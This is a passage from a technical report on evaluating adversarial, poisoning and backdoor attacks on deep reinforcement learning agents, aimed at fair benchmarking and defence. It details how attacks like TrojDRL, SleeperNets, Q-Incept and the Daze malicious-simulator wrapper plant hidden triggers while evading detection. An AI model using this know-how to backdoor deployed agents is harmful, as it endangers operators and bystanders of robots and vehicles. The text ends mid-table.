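# Evaluating adversarial and poisoning attacks on deep reinforcement learning agents: methods and choice of benchmark

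## Deep reinforcement learning agents, the attacks on them, and the games used for testing

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network to choose the actions, which lets the agent work from raw input such as the pixels of a screen. An adversarial attack on an agent is an attempt to make it act badly, either by interfering while it learns or by misleading it afterwards. Researchers mostly test these attacks in old video games and simulated control tasks.

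### An agent playing Breakout

Breakout is an Atari game from the 1970s. The player has five lives and slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks at the top. The Farama Foundation, which maintains the current software for running Atari games as tests, lists four actions on its *Breakout* page: do nothing, press FIRE to serve the ball, move right and move left.

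The *state* is everything that determines what happens next in the game. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, note that the next state on this console can be worked out from the contents of its memory, only 128 bytes, and the joystick input. The agent normally has no access to that memory. It receives an *observation*, usually the picture on the screen. A single picture shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving, so Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave their agent the last four pictures together, in greyscale and shrunk to 84 × 84 pixels.

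After each *action* the agent receives a *reward*, which in Breakout is the change in score. Under Atari's rules, a red or orange brick is worth 7 points, a yellow or green one 4, and an aqua or blue one 1. The maximum score is 864, for clearing two walls. Losing a life doesn't lower the score, but it leaves the player with one less life for breaking bricks.

The *return* is the sum of rewards over an episode, here one full game. Learning algorithms usually shrink later rewards by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1, so that the return from step t onwards is

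R_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …

Suppose the agent breaks a blue brick now and a red one 60 decisions later, which is about four seconds of play if it decides on every fourth frame. The undiscounted return is 1 + 7 = 8. With γ = 0.99, the red brick counts for 7 × 0.99⁶⁰, or about 3.8, and the discounted return is about 4.8. Machado and colleagues point out that Atari agents commonly learn from the discounted return while researchers grade them on the undiscounted score. Mnih and colleagues also replaced every positive reward with 1 during training, so red and blue bricks counted the same in training but not in the score. Researchers who report that an attack lowered the "return" have to specify which of these quantities fell.

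A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action from what it observes. It gives either a single action or a probability for each action. The *action value* Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and plays as well as possible from then on. When the ball is dropping just to the left of the paddle, moving left has a high action value and moving right a low one. When the ball is up among the bricks, all four actions have nearly the same value, because the agent has time to correct a mistake. An attacker who can force one wrong move makes the agent lose a life in the first situation but has almost no effect in the second.

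Two learning algorithms appear repeatedly in work on attacks. One is DQN (deep Q-network), the method of Mnih and colleagues, which trains a network to estimate the value of every action. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, occasionally takes a random one, and stores each step in a memory. DQN then draws random samples from that memory and moves each estimate towards the reward received plus γ times the best estimate for the next situation.

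*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), which adjusts the policy directly. The agent plays for a fixed number of steps, estimates how much better or worse than expected each action turned out, and makes the better actions more probable over several passes through the same data. Clipping removes the incentive to change any action's probability by more than a set proportion, typically 20%, in one round.

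The resulting agents vary enormously in how well they play, so "a trained Breakout agent" can mean very different levels of skill. *Interpretable experiential learning based on state history and global feedback* (2026) gives average Breakout scores of 168 for the 2013 DQN and 837 to 864 for R2D2, a 2019 successor that nearly reaches the maximum.

### Where an attacker can act

The agent under attack is called the *victim*. An attacker can change what the trained victim observes, tamper with the data or environment it learns from, or control the behaviour of its opponent in a game.

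By 2014 researchers had shown that changes too small for a person to notice could make an image classifier mislabel a picture. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) applied this idea to trained agents, whose scores fell sharply in every game tested. *RoAd-RL* (2026), a recent software library for testing robustness, credits that paper with the first systematic demonstration. An attack that alters what an agent observes is called an *observation attack*, or in some papers an evasion attack.

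In Breakout, an attacker can alter the screen image before it reaches the agent's network. When the ball is falling to the left, the attacker changes some pixels so that the network gives "move right" the highest estimated value. The agent moves right and loses a life, although the game has followed its normal rules. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) notes that an attacker confined to observations can do damage only through the agent's own poor choice of action.

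Huang and colleagues illustrated two versions of the attack in Pong, a table-tennis video game. In one, the attacker drew a fake ball below the real one, and the agent lost the point. In the other, the change was so slight that it vanished when they converted the picture to 8-bit values. An attacker would have to make this change inside the agent's software, because a screen could not display it.

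An agent's wrong move also has more consequences than a wrong label on a photograph. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use a learned model of their surroundings, notes that a perturbation can alter the action, the states that follow and the accumulated reward. In Breakout, for example, an agent that misses its first ball has four lives left for the rest of the game.

**Training data and environment.** A *poisoning attack* changes the observations, actions, rewards or environment dynamics from which the agent learns. The crudest aim is to stop the agent learning anything useful, which was the subject of a technical report cited by Huang and colleagues. *TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated the first *backdoor* in a deep reinforcement learning agent. A backdoor is behaviour planted in training that appears only when a *trigger* is present, so it is harder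 to notice than a failure to learn.

Their trigger was a patch of 3 × 3 pixels in the upper left corner of the screen. Say the attacker wants the paddle to go right whenever the patch appears; moving right is then the *target action*. On a small share of training steps the attacker stamps the patch on the screen, sets the reward to +1 if the agent moves right and to −1 if it does anything else. The agent learns Breakout from the untouched steps and the planted response from the others. Altering as little as 0.025% of the training data was enough. *BehaviorGuard* (2026), which proposes a defence, writes the attacker's two aims compactly, with x for an observation and f(x) for the same observation with the trigger added:

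π_backdoored(· | x) ≈ π_clean(· | x)  and  π_backdoored(· | f(x)) ≈ π_target(· | f(x))

The first condition keeps the owner from becoming suspicious, so an evaluation that checks only the second is incomplete.

Kiourti and colleagues considered two possible attackers, a firm that trains the agent for a client and the supplier of the environment in which the client trains it. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) studies the second with an attack that does not change the rewards. One of the attacked agents drives a car through an intersection. Without the trigger, it waits for another car to turn and then proceeds, but when the trigger is in view, it begins to stop, then continues and hits the other car.

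**An opponent's behaviour.** Both routes assume access that many attackers lack. A pedestrian can step in front of a self-driving car but cannot edit its camera images. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) tested whether an attacker could do harm just by acting in the same environment as the victim. They used two-player games between simulated robots, including one in which a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The runner, their victim, was already trained and no longer learning, so finding a way to beat it was an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. They solved it with PPO in less than 3% of the training steps the victim had needed.

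The resulting blocker never stands up. It falls to the ground in a contorted position and wins 86% of the games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. To find out why, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner. The "blinded" runner then won 99% of its games against the same adversary, which is strong evidence that the attack worked by changing what the runner saw, not by physically obstructing it.

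The method was less reliable in a sumo game, where a player who falls over loses at once. The adversary learned to kneel in the centre, and one victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games. But against two other victims, the adversary did worse than ordinary trained opponents.

The categories overlap in practice. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) describes BackdooRL, a 2021 attack in which the attacker poisons the training and later triggers the backdoor by playing a particular sequence of moves as the agent's opponent. It also describes a later attack that writes a backdoor into the weights of a trained network without using any training data. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead classifies attacks by whether they disturb states, actions, rewards or the model. Classifying them by point of access is more useful for planning a test, because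 the point of access determines what the attacker must be able to do and when.

### The test environments

The most common testing ground is the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), which Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) built around an emulator of the Atari 2600 console and described in *The Arcade Learning Environment*. The ALE accepts the joystick's 18 possible inputs and returns the screen image, the score and whether the game has ended. Bellemare and colleagues wanted games that were varied, challenging for people, and written by outsiders, so that no experimenter could shape the test to suit a method. The standard suite has about 60 games. One DQN design can learn many of them, but as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes, a network trained for one game cannot play another well. An attack study on ten games therefore needs at least ten trained networks to attack.

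Computing time matters for that reason, and the ALE runs at up to 6,000 frames a second, a hundred times the speed of the console. Every game has its own score. The console has no source of randomness, and the ALE can save and restore a position, so an evaluator can play the same moment with and without the attack.

Machado and colleagues warned that when a game is perfectly repeatable, an agent can score highly by memorising a sequence of moves. Such an agent ignores the screen, so an observation attack would fail against it and the agent would look robust for the wrong reason. Their remedy was *sticky actions*, which give the emulator some probability of repeating the previous action instead of executing the new one. According to the Farama Foundation's *Environments* page, that probability is 25% in the current version of the games and zero in the older version 4, which researchers can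 still load.

In Breakout, the ball stays out of play until the agent presses FIRE, both at the start and after each lost life. Until then, the score can't change and the game can't end. A backdoor with "do nothing" as its target action could therefore stall the game instead of making the agent lose. Kiourti and colleagues avoided this by keeping the trigger off the screen while the ball was out of play.

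MuJoCo is a physics engine for simulating jointed bodies. In MuJoCo tasks, the agent typically receives positions and velocities instead of pixels, and it applies continuous forces instead of choosing from a short list of moves. Schulman and colleagues tuned PPO on seven of these tasks, including a hopping leg and a running "half-cheetah", because they wanted a benchmark that required little computation. A million training steps were enough for each task.

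Failure is easier to interpret in driving tasks. HighwayEnv, a collection from the Farama Foundation, covers highways, merging, intersections and parking. In the default setup of its *Highway* task, the agent shares four lanes with 50 other vehicles, earns reward for speed and receives −1 for a collision, so the reward combines speed and safety. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) instead gives each task a reward and a separate cost, which the agent incurs by, for example, entering a hazardous area or knocking over a vase. The agent must maximise its return while keeping the total cost under a limit. An attack could raise the cost without changing the return, so a test that recorded only the return would miss it.

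The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) tests teams of agents in 14 small battles from the strategy game StarCraft II. Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues (2019), in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge*, assigned a separate agent to each unit, limited what it could see to its surroundings, and scored the team by its win rate against the game's scripted opponent. Most earlier papers on cooperating agents, they wrote, had used one-off toy problems, which made progress hard to measure. Some of the battles are even, and in others the team is outnumbered. A few, according to *SMACv2* (2022), require one particular tactic, such as six units holding a narrow corridor against 24. Teams also give an attacker more points to attack. Wu and colleagues describe a backdoor for cooperating agents that works even if only a few members of the team can see the trigger.

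Researchers have chosen test environments partly for convenience. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) objects that most backdoor experiments use Atari-style games or simple control tasks in which the attacker can rewrite the entire observation. On a physical robot, an attacker may be able to tamper with only one part of the input, leaving the other readings correct.

If a paper reports a 90% drop in a Breakout agent's score, the victim could have averaged 168 points before the attack, or 850. The attacker may have needed the network's weights and control of every frame, or only a small patch in the corner of the screen. The figure also doesn't show whether the same attack would work in Pong, let alone on a simulated highway. An evaluation therefore has to report an attack's success together with how well the victim played, what the attacker needed, and which tasks were tested.

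## Stating what the attacker can see, change and spend

A *threat model* is a statement of what the attacker knows, can change and wants. An evaluation also needs a budget, which limits how much the attacker may change. Evaluators should fix all four before the first run, because otherwise they can choose them to make the results look better.

### Knowledge

An attacker who has the network's weights can calculate which small change to an observation will alter the agent's action most. An attacker who sees only the network's outputs has to find such a change by repeated trials, or calculate it on a substitute network and hope that it also works on the original. An attacker who can't see even the outputs has to rely on the substitute.

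Giving the attacker the agent's weights is realistic if anyone can download the agent, and it also suits an owner who wants to know the worst case. Withholding the weights gives a better idea of the danger to an agent that runs on a company's own server. However, a failed attack is then weaker evidence that the agent is robust, since a better-informed attacker might have succeeded.

The usual labels, "white-box" and "black-box", give too little information about poisoning attacks, where the attacker may also know the learning algorithm, the task or the rewards. *BadRL* (Cui, Han and colleagues) calls its backdoor attack black-box because the attacker doesn't know the victim's learning algorithm or the rules of its environment. But this attacker is much stronger than the label implies. Before the attack begins, they may play a clean simulator of the task for as long as they like, which lets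 them estimate the value of every action. They also tune the trigger with gradients from a policy network, which they would have to take from either the victim or a substitute.

### Access

The attacker may be able to change observations, actions, rewards or the environment's dynamics, and each combination corresponds to a different real situation. Kiourti and colleagues let the dishonest training firm change observations, actions and rewards, while the dishonest environment supplier could change observations and rewards but not the agent's actions. Neither could alter the network's architecture or the learning algorithm.

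They compared the two in Breakout by starting at a random moment and showing the trigger at every step until the agent lost a life. The stronger attacker's agent lasted 24 steps on average and the weaker one's lasted 26, compared with 723 for an agent with no backdoor. Control over actions added almost nothing here. This is a reason to test the weaker attacker first, because if it succeeds, the stronger one can too.

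When the attack happens also matters. *Angel or Demon* (2026), a study of how training methods affect backdoors, separates an attacker who interferes while the provider trains the agent from one who downloads the finished agent, retrains it with a backdoor and republishes it. The second attacker needs no access to the provider. Someone who poisons recorded data needs even less. By contrast, *BAFFLE* (2022) points out that most attacks on agents that learn by playing assume the attacker can break into the environment or the training process.

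An attacker may also be able to change only some of the agent's sensor inputs. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* tested backdoors on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot that steers by a camera and a laser rangefinder. A patch on the floor changes the camera image but leaves the laser readings correct. With 5% of training steps poisoned, the trigger worked on the real robot in 34.5% of trials under TrojDRL and 57.0% under BadRL. A new method reached 83.5% when the patch's appearance varied during training, but only 43.4% when it stayed fixed. Success rates near 100% in Atari are therefore poor predictors of success on robots like this one.

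### Goal

The simplest attack goal is to lower the victim's return. It requires no theory of what the attacker wants, and the drop in return is a direct measure of damage. However, *RAT*, which presents attacks that steer agents into chosen behaviours, argues that rewards are usually too generic to capture complex safety requirements. For example, an attack that raised only the separate safety cost in Safety-Gymnasium would not change the return, so this measure would miss it.

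A target action is more precise, and an evaluator can check at every step whether the agent took it. But control is not the same as harm, since a wrong move costs almost nothing while the ball is up among the bricks. Cui and colleagues therefore poison only situations in which the target action a† is expensive, measured by what this report calls the *action cost*:

action cost(s) = Q\*(s, best action) − Q\*(s, a†)

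Here Q\* is the action value under the best possible play.

The most ambitious goal is a whole target policy, so that the trigger switches the agent to different behavior over many steps. BackdooRL, for example, makes a simulated fighter fall over quickly. This goal comes closest to what a real saboteur might want, but it demands a lot of access, since the BackdooRL attacker needs full control of training. It is also harder to score, because no single action counts as success.

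### Budget

For an observation attack, the budget is usually the *perturbation budget* ε, the largest change allowed to an observation. It means nothing without a norm, the rule for measuring the size of a change. Under the most common one, ℓ∞, no pixel may change by more than ε:

max over pixels i of |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε

No single value of ε describes both an attacker who may change every pixel slightly and one who may change nine pixels completely. The evaluator also has to state how many time steps the attacker may disturb, because an attack on every frame takes more effort and is easier to notice than one on a few critical frames.

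For poisoning, the main figure is the *poisoning rate* β, the share of training steps the attacker alters. Low rates are harder to detect and disturb the agent's normal learning less. But comparing rates can mislead when training runs differ in length. Kiourti and colleagues poisoned 20,000 of 80 million steps, or 0.025%. A rate of 0.3% over 15 million steps is twelve times as high but only 2.25 times as many poisoned steps, so a report should give both the rate and the number of poisoned steps. Notation can also mislead, since Cui and colleagues write ε for the share of poisoned steps.

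The size of reward changes needs its own limit, because many training programs clip rewards to a narrow range and an owner can easily scan for values the game could never produce.

### Poisoning during play and after it

During training, an agent alternates between playing and updating its network from a record of that play. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, distinguish attacks by when they occur in this cycle.

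In *inner-loop* poisoning, the attacker acts during the episode. At each step they see the current observation and must immediately decide whether to add the trigger to it. If they add it, they replace the reward after the agent acts, without knowing how the episode will end. In *outer-loop* poisoning, the attacker waits until the episode ends, reads the whole record, and alters selected steps before the agent learns from them.

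Hindsight helps because the target action may have bad consequences later. Suppose that taking it costs the agent 3 points of discounted future return. TrojDRL pays +1 for obeying the trigger and −1 for ignoring it, a difference of only 2, so the agent still does better by ignoring it. The SleeperNets attacker can estimate from the finished episode how much return followed the triggered step, and subtract it from the reward:

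r′ₜ = (+c for the target action, −c for any other) − α·γ·V̂(sₜ₊₁)

V̂(sₜ₊₁) is the estimated return from the next step onwards, and α sets how much of it to cancel. With α = 1 and an accurate estimate, that future return cancels and only ±c remains.

Q-Incept, the attack in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2025), uses hindsight differently. It picks out steps that led to a high return, adds the trigger to the stored observation and replaces the stored action with the target action. The agent then learns as if it had taken the target action and the high return had followed. Q-Incept also keeps every altered reward within the game's natural range.

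The same research group has changed its emphasis on how much extra access the outer loop requires. In the SleeperNets paper, Rathbun and colleagues wrote that inner-loop and outer-loop attacks need the same access, because the attacker has already broken into the training computer. *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, which introduces an inner-loop attack called Daze, describes the outer loop as more invasive, often requiring malware that can read the computer's memory. Both descriptions are correct, but for different attackers. An intruder on the training computer can wait for the episode to end without needing more access, whereas someone who only supplied the simulator never sees the stored record.

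The five attacks differ as follows.

| Attack | When the attacker decides | Observations | Actions | Rewards | Also needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL | During play | Changes | Changes, in the strong version only | Changes | A position between agent and environment |
| BadRL | During play | Changes | Changes, in the strong version only | Changes | A clean simulator of the task |
| SleeperNets | After the episode | Changes | Reads | Reads and changes | Access to stored episodes |
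| Q-Incept | After the episode | Changes | Changes in the record only | Reads and changes, within natural limits | Stored episodes and a network to estimate action values |
| Daze | During play | Changes | Reads, and sometimes executes random ones instead | No access | Control of the simulator |

### A simulator that punishes disobedience

Developers train robots in simulators because practice on real hardware is slow and expensive. Robotics simulators such as MuJoCo and PyBullet take an action and return the next state, and the user's own code computes the reward. A malicious developer who publishes such a simulator therefore can't see or change the rewards, and can't know what task the user will set. TrojDRL, SleeperNets and Q-Incept all fail under these conditions.

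Daze relies on the fact that acting at random is a bad idea in nearly every task. The attacker wraps the simulator in a short program with three modes:

1. Normally, the program passes actions and observations through unchanged. With probability β, it adds the trigger to the observation it returns.
2. If the agent responds to the trigger with the target action, the program doesn't advance the simulation. It returns the same observation without the trigger, and the agent chooses again.
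3. If the agent responds with anything else, the program ignores the agent's choices for several steps and executes random actions. During this time the agent is "dazed", and a second pattern marks its observations.

Take Breakout with "do nothing" as the target action. The ball is falling to the left of the paddle when the trigger appears. If the agent does nothing, the game waits, the trigger vanishes, and the agent can still move left and hit the ball. If it moves left straight away, the program makes eight random moves, about half a second of play, and the agent may well lose a life. The user's code records the resulting score honestly. In symbols, with V(s) for the return the agent can expect from situation s under its own policy, obeying is worth about V(s), while disobeying begins with a random action a′, and

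average over random a′ of Q(s, a′) < V(s)

Over many repetitions, the agent learns that obeying the trigger is safe. This is no longer true after deployment, because the real game keeps running and an agent that stands still when it sees the trigger misses the ball.

The researchers prove that if random actions are never the best choice, any policy that is optimal in the altered simulator always follows the trigger and is also optimal in the original task. The assumption fails in some situations, such as a choice between two equally short routes. They argue that the result should usually still hold, because a dazed agent will soon reach a situation where random actions do hurt. The proof covers only optimal policies, which trained networks only approximate, so the evidence that the attack works in practice comes from experiments.

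The researchers trained PPO agents on three MuJoCo tasks, Half Cheetah, Hopper and Reacher (a jointed arm), with β = 1% and five seeds. They tested each agent over 100 episodes. The target action set every control to −1, which makes the agent fall over or stop moving, and an action counted as a success if every control was within 0.2 of that value. The *attack success rate* (ASR), here the share of triggered situations in which the agent took the target action, was 92.4% for Half Cheetah, 94.1% for Hopper and 98.5% for Reacher. TrojDRL's ASR ranged from 20.3% to 65.5%, and SleeperNets' was below 8%.

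The *benign return*, which is the poisoned agent's return without the trigger, stayed close to normal. In Half Cheetah it was 1,628, against 1,736 for unpoisoned agents, a gap of about one standard deviation. In the other two tasks it was slightly above normal. The PPO agents performed poorly, but the attack also worked on much better ones. Half Cheetah agents trained with another algorithm, TD3, had a return of 14,660 and responded to the trigger as the attacker intended 99.5% of the time.

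Two features of the set-up favoured Daze. The trigger was an artificial extra number at the end of the observation, which is easier to learn than a trigger in a camera image would be. The rival attacks were designed for games with a short list of actions, so the researchers had to make their own versions for continuous controls, and they concede that better adaptations might perform better.

In a further test on Hopper, the severity of the punishment mattered more than how often the trigger appeared, which supports the explanation of why Daze works. Making the daze one-eighth as long at the same β cut success to about 40%, while raising β to 2% at the original length lowered it to 85.8%.

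On Atari, with β = 0.3% and again five seeds, Daze's attack success rate was 99.3% in Q\*bert, 99.9% in Frogger, 99.4% in Pacman and 97.6% in Breakout. These rates are close to those of SleeperNets and Q-Incept, which had full access to the rewards. Benign return in Breakout was 466, compared with 477 without poisoning. DQN agents were harder to poison reliably. In Breakout at the same β, average success was 74.1% with a standard deviation of 17.1 points across seeds, and it took β = 1% to reach 90.1%.

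These rates of β understate how much of training Daze alters, because they count only the steps that show the trigger. In Half Cheetah, the agent was dazed for another 2% of training steps, so the attacker interfered with about 3% in total. In the Atari games, dazed steps added at most 0.23%. The researchers report both figures, and also that a higher β did not help the rival attacks.

The researchers then trained agents in PyBullet for two physical tasks: the intersection crossing from the previous section, with small wheeled robots as the cars, and a task in which a robot called Fetch carries a ball on a plate to a table. Both agents received images from a depth camera, and the trigger was a plus-shaped object in front of the robot. The simulator varied the object's position and size during training. For the real trials, the researchers cut the shape out of foam and hung it from the ceiling.

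Both real robots performed their tasks without the trigger. With it, the wheeled robot crashed, while Fetch spun to the left, hit a wall and dropped the ball. The evidence is videos and plots of the robots' speeds from two runs per task. The reported success rates for these tasks, 92.3% and 93.2%, come from the simulator. The trial therefore shows that such a backdoor can still work after transfer to hardware, but it doesn't establish how often.

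The Daze paper presents its attack as the first backdoor attack that needs no access to rewards and the first to carry over from a simulator to a real robot. The reward claim needs qualifying, because an earlier poisoning attack, *Execute Order 66*, succeeded in two Atari games by altering only a small fraction of training observations, with no control over policy or reward. However, it made agents misbehave in particular target states rather than whenever a trigger appeared. On the robot claim, the TurtleBot3 study appeared within weeks of Daze, so the order matters little.

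Daze can also leave the defender without a clean environment for testing, since the owner's only simulator might be the malicious one. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a method for spotting triggers while an agent is running, requires such an environment, although it assumes that the owner can't inspect the agent's network. Watching the training may not help much either, because legitimate simulators routinely add noise to observations and actions to prepare robots for the real world, and Daze's alterations can pass for this noise. The Daze paper recommends simulators whose code the user can read, but warns that inspection can miss things.

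### Triggers that belong in the scene

*Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers* (Ashcraft and Karra, 2021) examines *in-distribution triggers*, which are patterns the environment can generate by itself. In Breakout, one could be a particular combination of ball position, speed and direction. A *simple trigger* is a pattern the environment cannot generate. A white square in the corner of the Breakout screen is a simple trigger, so it would look suspicious.

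The demonstration used LavaWorld, a small grid in which the agent must reach a green square without stepping in lava. A river of lava with one gap crosses the grid, and three more lava squares lie elsewhere. When those three squares happen to form a cross or a T with the river, the altered reward function rewards the agent only for walking into the pattern. The trained agent reached the goal in 97 of 100 ordinary episodes and walked into the lava pattern in 94 of 100 triggered ones. The attacker needed control of the environment and its rewards, but did not have to add anything foreign to the screen.

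Events can also act as triggers. BackdooRL's trigger is a series of legal moves, and *BAFFLE* describes another attack triggered by a nearby car's acceleration or braking. A defender who examines one observation at a time would find nothing unusual in either.

The boundary is not always obvious. In *UNIDOOR* (2025), the trigger is often a single number in the observation. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, one trigger is a cart position of −4.8, which can't arise in play because the episode normally ends once the cart is 2.4 from the centre. In Acrobot, a swinging two-part arm, one trigger sets the cosine of the first joint's angle to 1, which is its value whenever the upper part hangs straight down.

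Many defences look for anomalies, so they can miss in-distribution triggers. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2024) tested a defence that learns which patterns of variation occur in clean screens and removes everything else from the agent's input. The defence erased a white 3 × 3 square from Breakout but failed against a backdoor triggered by a missing tile in the wall, because gaps in the wall are part of the game.

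Their definition is looser than Ashcraft and Karra's, however. They chose a gap that looks plausible but that the game's mechanics make practically impossible, so it lies outside Ω by the stricter definition. A trigger that really occurs in play can set off the backdoor without the attacker, causing failures that may show up in ordinary testing. A trigger that only looks natural avoids this. The proofs for SleeperNets, Q-Incept and Daze also assume that triggered observations never occur naturally, although SleeperNets can still work in practice if they occur rarely enough.

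Vyas and colleagues then looked for the trigger in the network's internal activity. In LavaWorld, they trained simple classifiers on this activity during clean episodes and used them to flag anything unusual. The classifiers detected up to 92% of the episodes containing a trigger, with 3% false alarms. This defense requires access to the network's weights and a clean environment. Whether a trigger is detectable therefore depends on what the defender can see, which a threat model should also specify.

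### How a hidden assumption spoils a comparison

Reported success rates for TrojDRL vary widely, probably in large part because the poisoning budgets differed. Cui and colleagues let the attacker poison 0.003% of training steps in Breakout, and report 26.78% success for TrojDRL and 100% for BadRL. Kiourti and colleagues used 0.025%, about eight times that budget, and measured 99% to 100% for TrojDRL across their games. The Daze experiments allowed 0.3%, a hundred times the budget of Cui and colleagues, and measured 98.5% for TrojDRL in Breakout.

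BadRL's attacker also had the clean simulator and used it to choose the most damaging moments to poison, while TrojDRL spread its few poisoned steps evenly. The result supports only the conclusion that, when attackers can poison very few steps, one with the simulator does much better than one without it. It doesn't show that TrojDRL is a weak attack in Breakout.

The TurtleBot3 comparison has a similar problem. All the attacks had the same β and could change only the camera image. Under the stated threat model, the attacker can only insert visual triggers into a small share of the training data and cannot change the reward function. But the winning method adds a separate training step that pushes the network directly towards the target action, which requires control of the learning algorithm, and the competing methods work by changing rewards. Some of the gap may therefore reflect the attackers'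 unequal powers rather than better patches.

A report on an attack should state:

- what the attacker can read, including weights, outputs, rewards and any clean copy of the task;
- which observations, actions, rewards or dynamics they can change, and whether they decide during play or afterwards;
- the goal, with the exact target action or policy;
- the budget, giving ε with its norm, β as a share and a count that includes every altered step, the range of altered rewards, and the number of steps attacked after training;
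- whether the trigger can occur in normal play, and how often it does;
- what the defender has, such as a clean environment, the weights or the training data;
- the same details for every rival attack, with any departure from its published settings.

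## Measuring a poisoning or backdoor attack

A backdoor attacker wants to control the agent when the trigger is present and keep its play normal when it is absent. Evaluators measure the first aim with the attack success rate (ASR) and the second with the benign return. Neither metric measures how much damage the backdoor can do, and published success rates depend heavily on how much the attacker could change the rewards.

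### Attack success rate and benign return

Write π′ for the poisoned agent's policy, f(s) for the observation s with the trigger added, and a† for the target action. Then

ASR = average over observations s of π′(a† | f(s))

benign return = average return of π′ over episodes without the trigger

To interpret a poisoned agent's benign return, the evaluator needs to compare it with the return of an agent trained in the same way without poisoning. The *benign return ratio* is the poisoned agent's benign return divided by the unpoisoned agent's return.

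In the SleeperNets paper, Rathbun and colleagues measured ASR as follows:

1. Generate an ordinary episode without the trigger.
2. Add the trigger to every observation in it.
3. Give each altered observation to the agent and record the probability of the target action.
4. Average these probabilities.

They took the return from the training curve, because that is what the owner sees. In the Q-Incept paper, Rathbun and colleagues averaged both measures over 100 episodes and five seeds.

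Suppose the target action in Breakout is "move right", and an evaluator adds the trigger to five observations. The agents' probabilities of moving right might be:

| Observation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned agent | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Unpoisoned agent | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

The attack success rate (ASR) is 85%. But the unpoisoned agent also moves right 25% of the time, because that is often the correct move. The backdoor therefore accounts for 60 percentage points. If the poisoned agent averages 430 points without the trigger and the unpoisoned agent averages 455, the benign return ratio is 430 / 455, or 94.5%.

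An evaluator who counts only the agent's most probable action could get a different ASR from the same data. If the poisoned agent preferred "move left" in the fourth observation, the ASR would be four out of five, or 80%. A report should state which version of ASR it uses.

Rathbun and colleagues capped the ratio at 100% in the SleeperNets paper, which hides any case where the poisoned agent did better than the normal one. The ratio is also misleading when returns are negative, as in CAGE-2, a task in which the agent defends a computer network. If poisoning lowered the return there from −40 to −50, the ratio would be 125%, which looks like an improvement. Reporting both agents' returns avoids the problem.

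### When the target action does no harm

Adding triggers to a finished episode tests which action the agent would choose at each step, but those actions are never carried out, so the test doesn't measure their consequences. An attack can therefore have a high ASR and do very little damage.

In one task in the SleeperNets paper, the agent traded Bitcoin on price data from 2020 to 2024. Rathbun and colleagues chose "bet everything on a fall in the price" as the target action because the price rose steeply over that period. Most attacks succeeded anyway. The researchers suspect this was because the agent could reverse its position the next day, so it risked only one day's price change. TrojDRL's attack success rate of 97.5% in this task doesn't measure how much money an attacker could make the agent lose.

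A direct measure of damage is the drop in return when the trigger is present:

damage = return of π′ without the trigger − return of π′ with the trigger

The evaluator also has to show the trigger to an unpoisoned agent. If that agent does badly too, the trigger itself is confusing, and the drop in performance is little evidence of a backdoor. Kiourti and colleagues made this control part of their definition of a successful attack. In Breakout, their unpoisoned agent survived for 723 steps with the trigger on the screen and 613 without it. The standard deviations were above 360, so the trigger did no visible harm by itself. Agents with a targeted backdoor also lasted over 600 steps without the trigger, but with it they typically failed at about the first ball, which takes roughly 20 steps to return to the paddle.

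Kiourti and colleagues also planted backdoors that had no target action. On poisoned steps, the attacker replaced the agent's action with a random one and set the reward to +1 regardless of the action. With the trigger present, the resulting agent lasted 20 steps in Breakout, slightly fewer than the agents with a target action. ASR is undefined for this attack, but it was as destructive as the targeted version, though it required more poisoned steps.

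In *The TrojAI Software Framework*, Karra, Ashcraft and Fendley (2020) measured success by return alone. Their agent played the Atari game Boxing, reading the clock, both scores and both boxers' positions from the console's memory. The trigger added 100 to these values, wrapping around at 256. They trained the agent with PPO in ten copies of the game at once. In two of the copies, they turned the trigger on and reversed the sign of every reward, so the agent learned to lose when the trigger was on and win when it was off.

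Over 100 games, the agent's average total reward was 52.22 without the trigger and −62.69 with it, a difference of almost 115 points. The probability of any single action could not show this reversal of behaviour.

But Karra and colleagues didn't test an unpoisoned agent under the trigger. Because the trigger shifts the positions the agent reads, an ordinary agent would probably also play worse. The backdoor is probably real, since confusion alone seems more likely to produce aimless boxing than such a heavy defeat. But it is unknown how many of the 115 points are due to the backdoor.

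**Win rates in BackdooRL.** In games between two agents, the natural measure is how often the victim wins. In *BACKDOORL*, Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021) first trained an agent to lose as quickly as possible by reversing its reward and penalizing each time step. They then generated games in which the victim played to win until its opponent showed the trigger, which was standing still for a short time, and played to lose afterwards. Finally, they trained a network with memory to imitate the victim in these games.

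The tests used four games between simulated robots, with 1,000 matches per condition. The figures are percentages of matches, from the victim's point of view.

| Game | No trigger: win / tie / loss | Trigger: win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|
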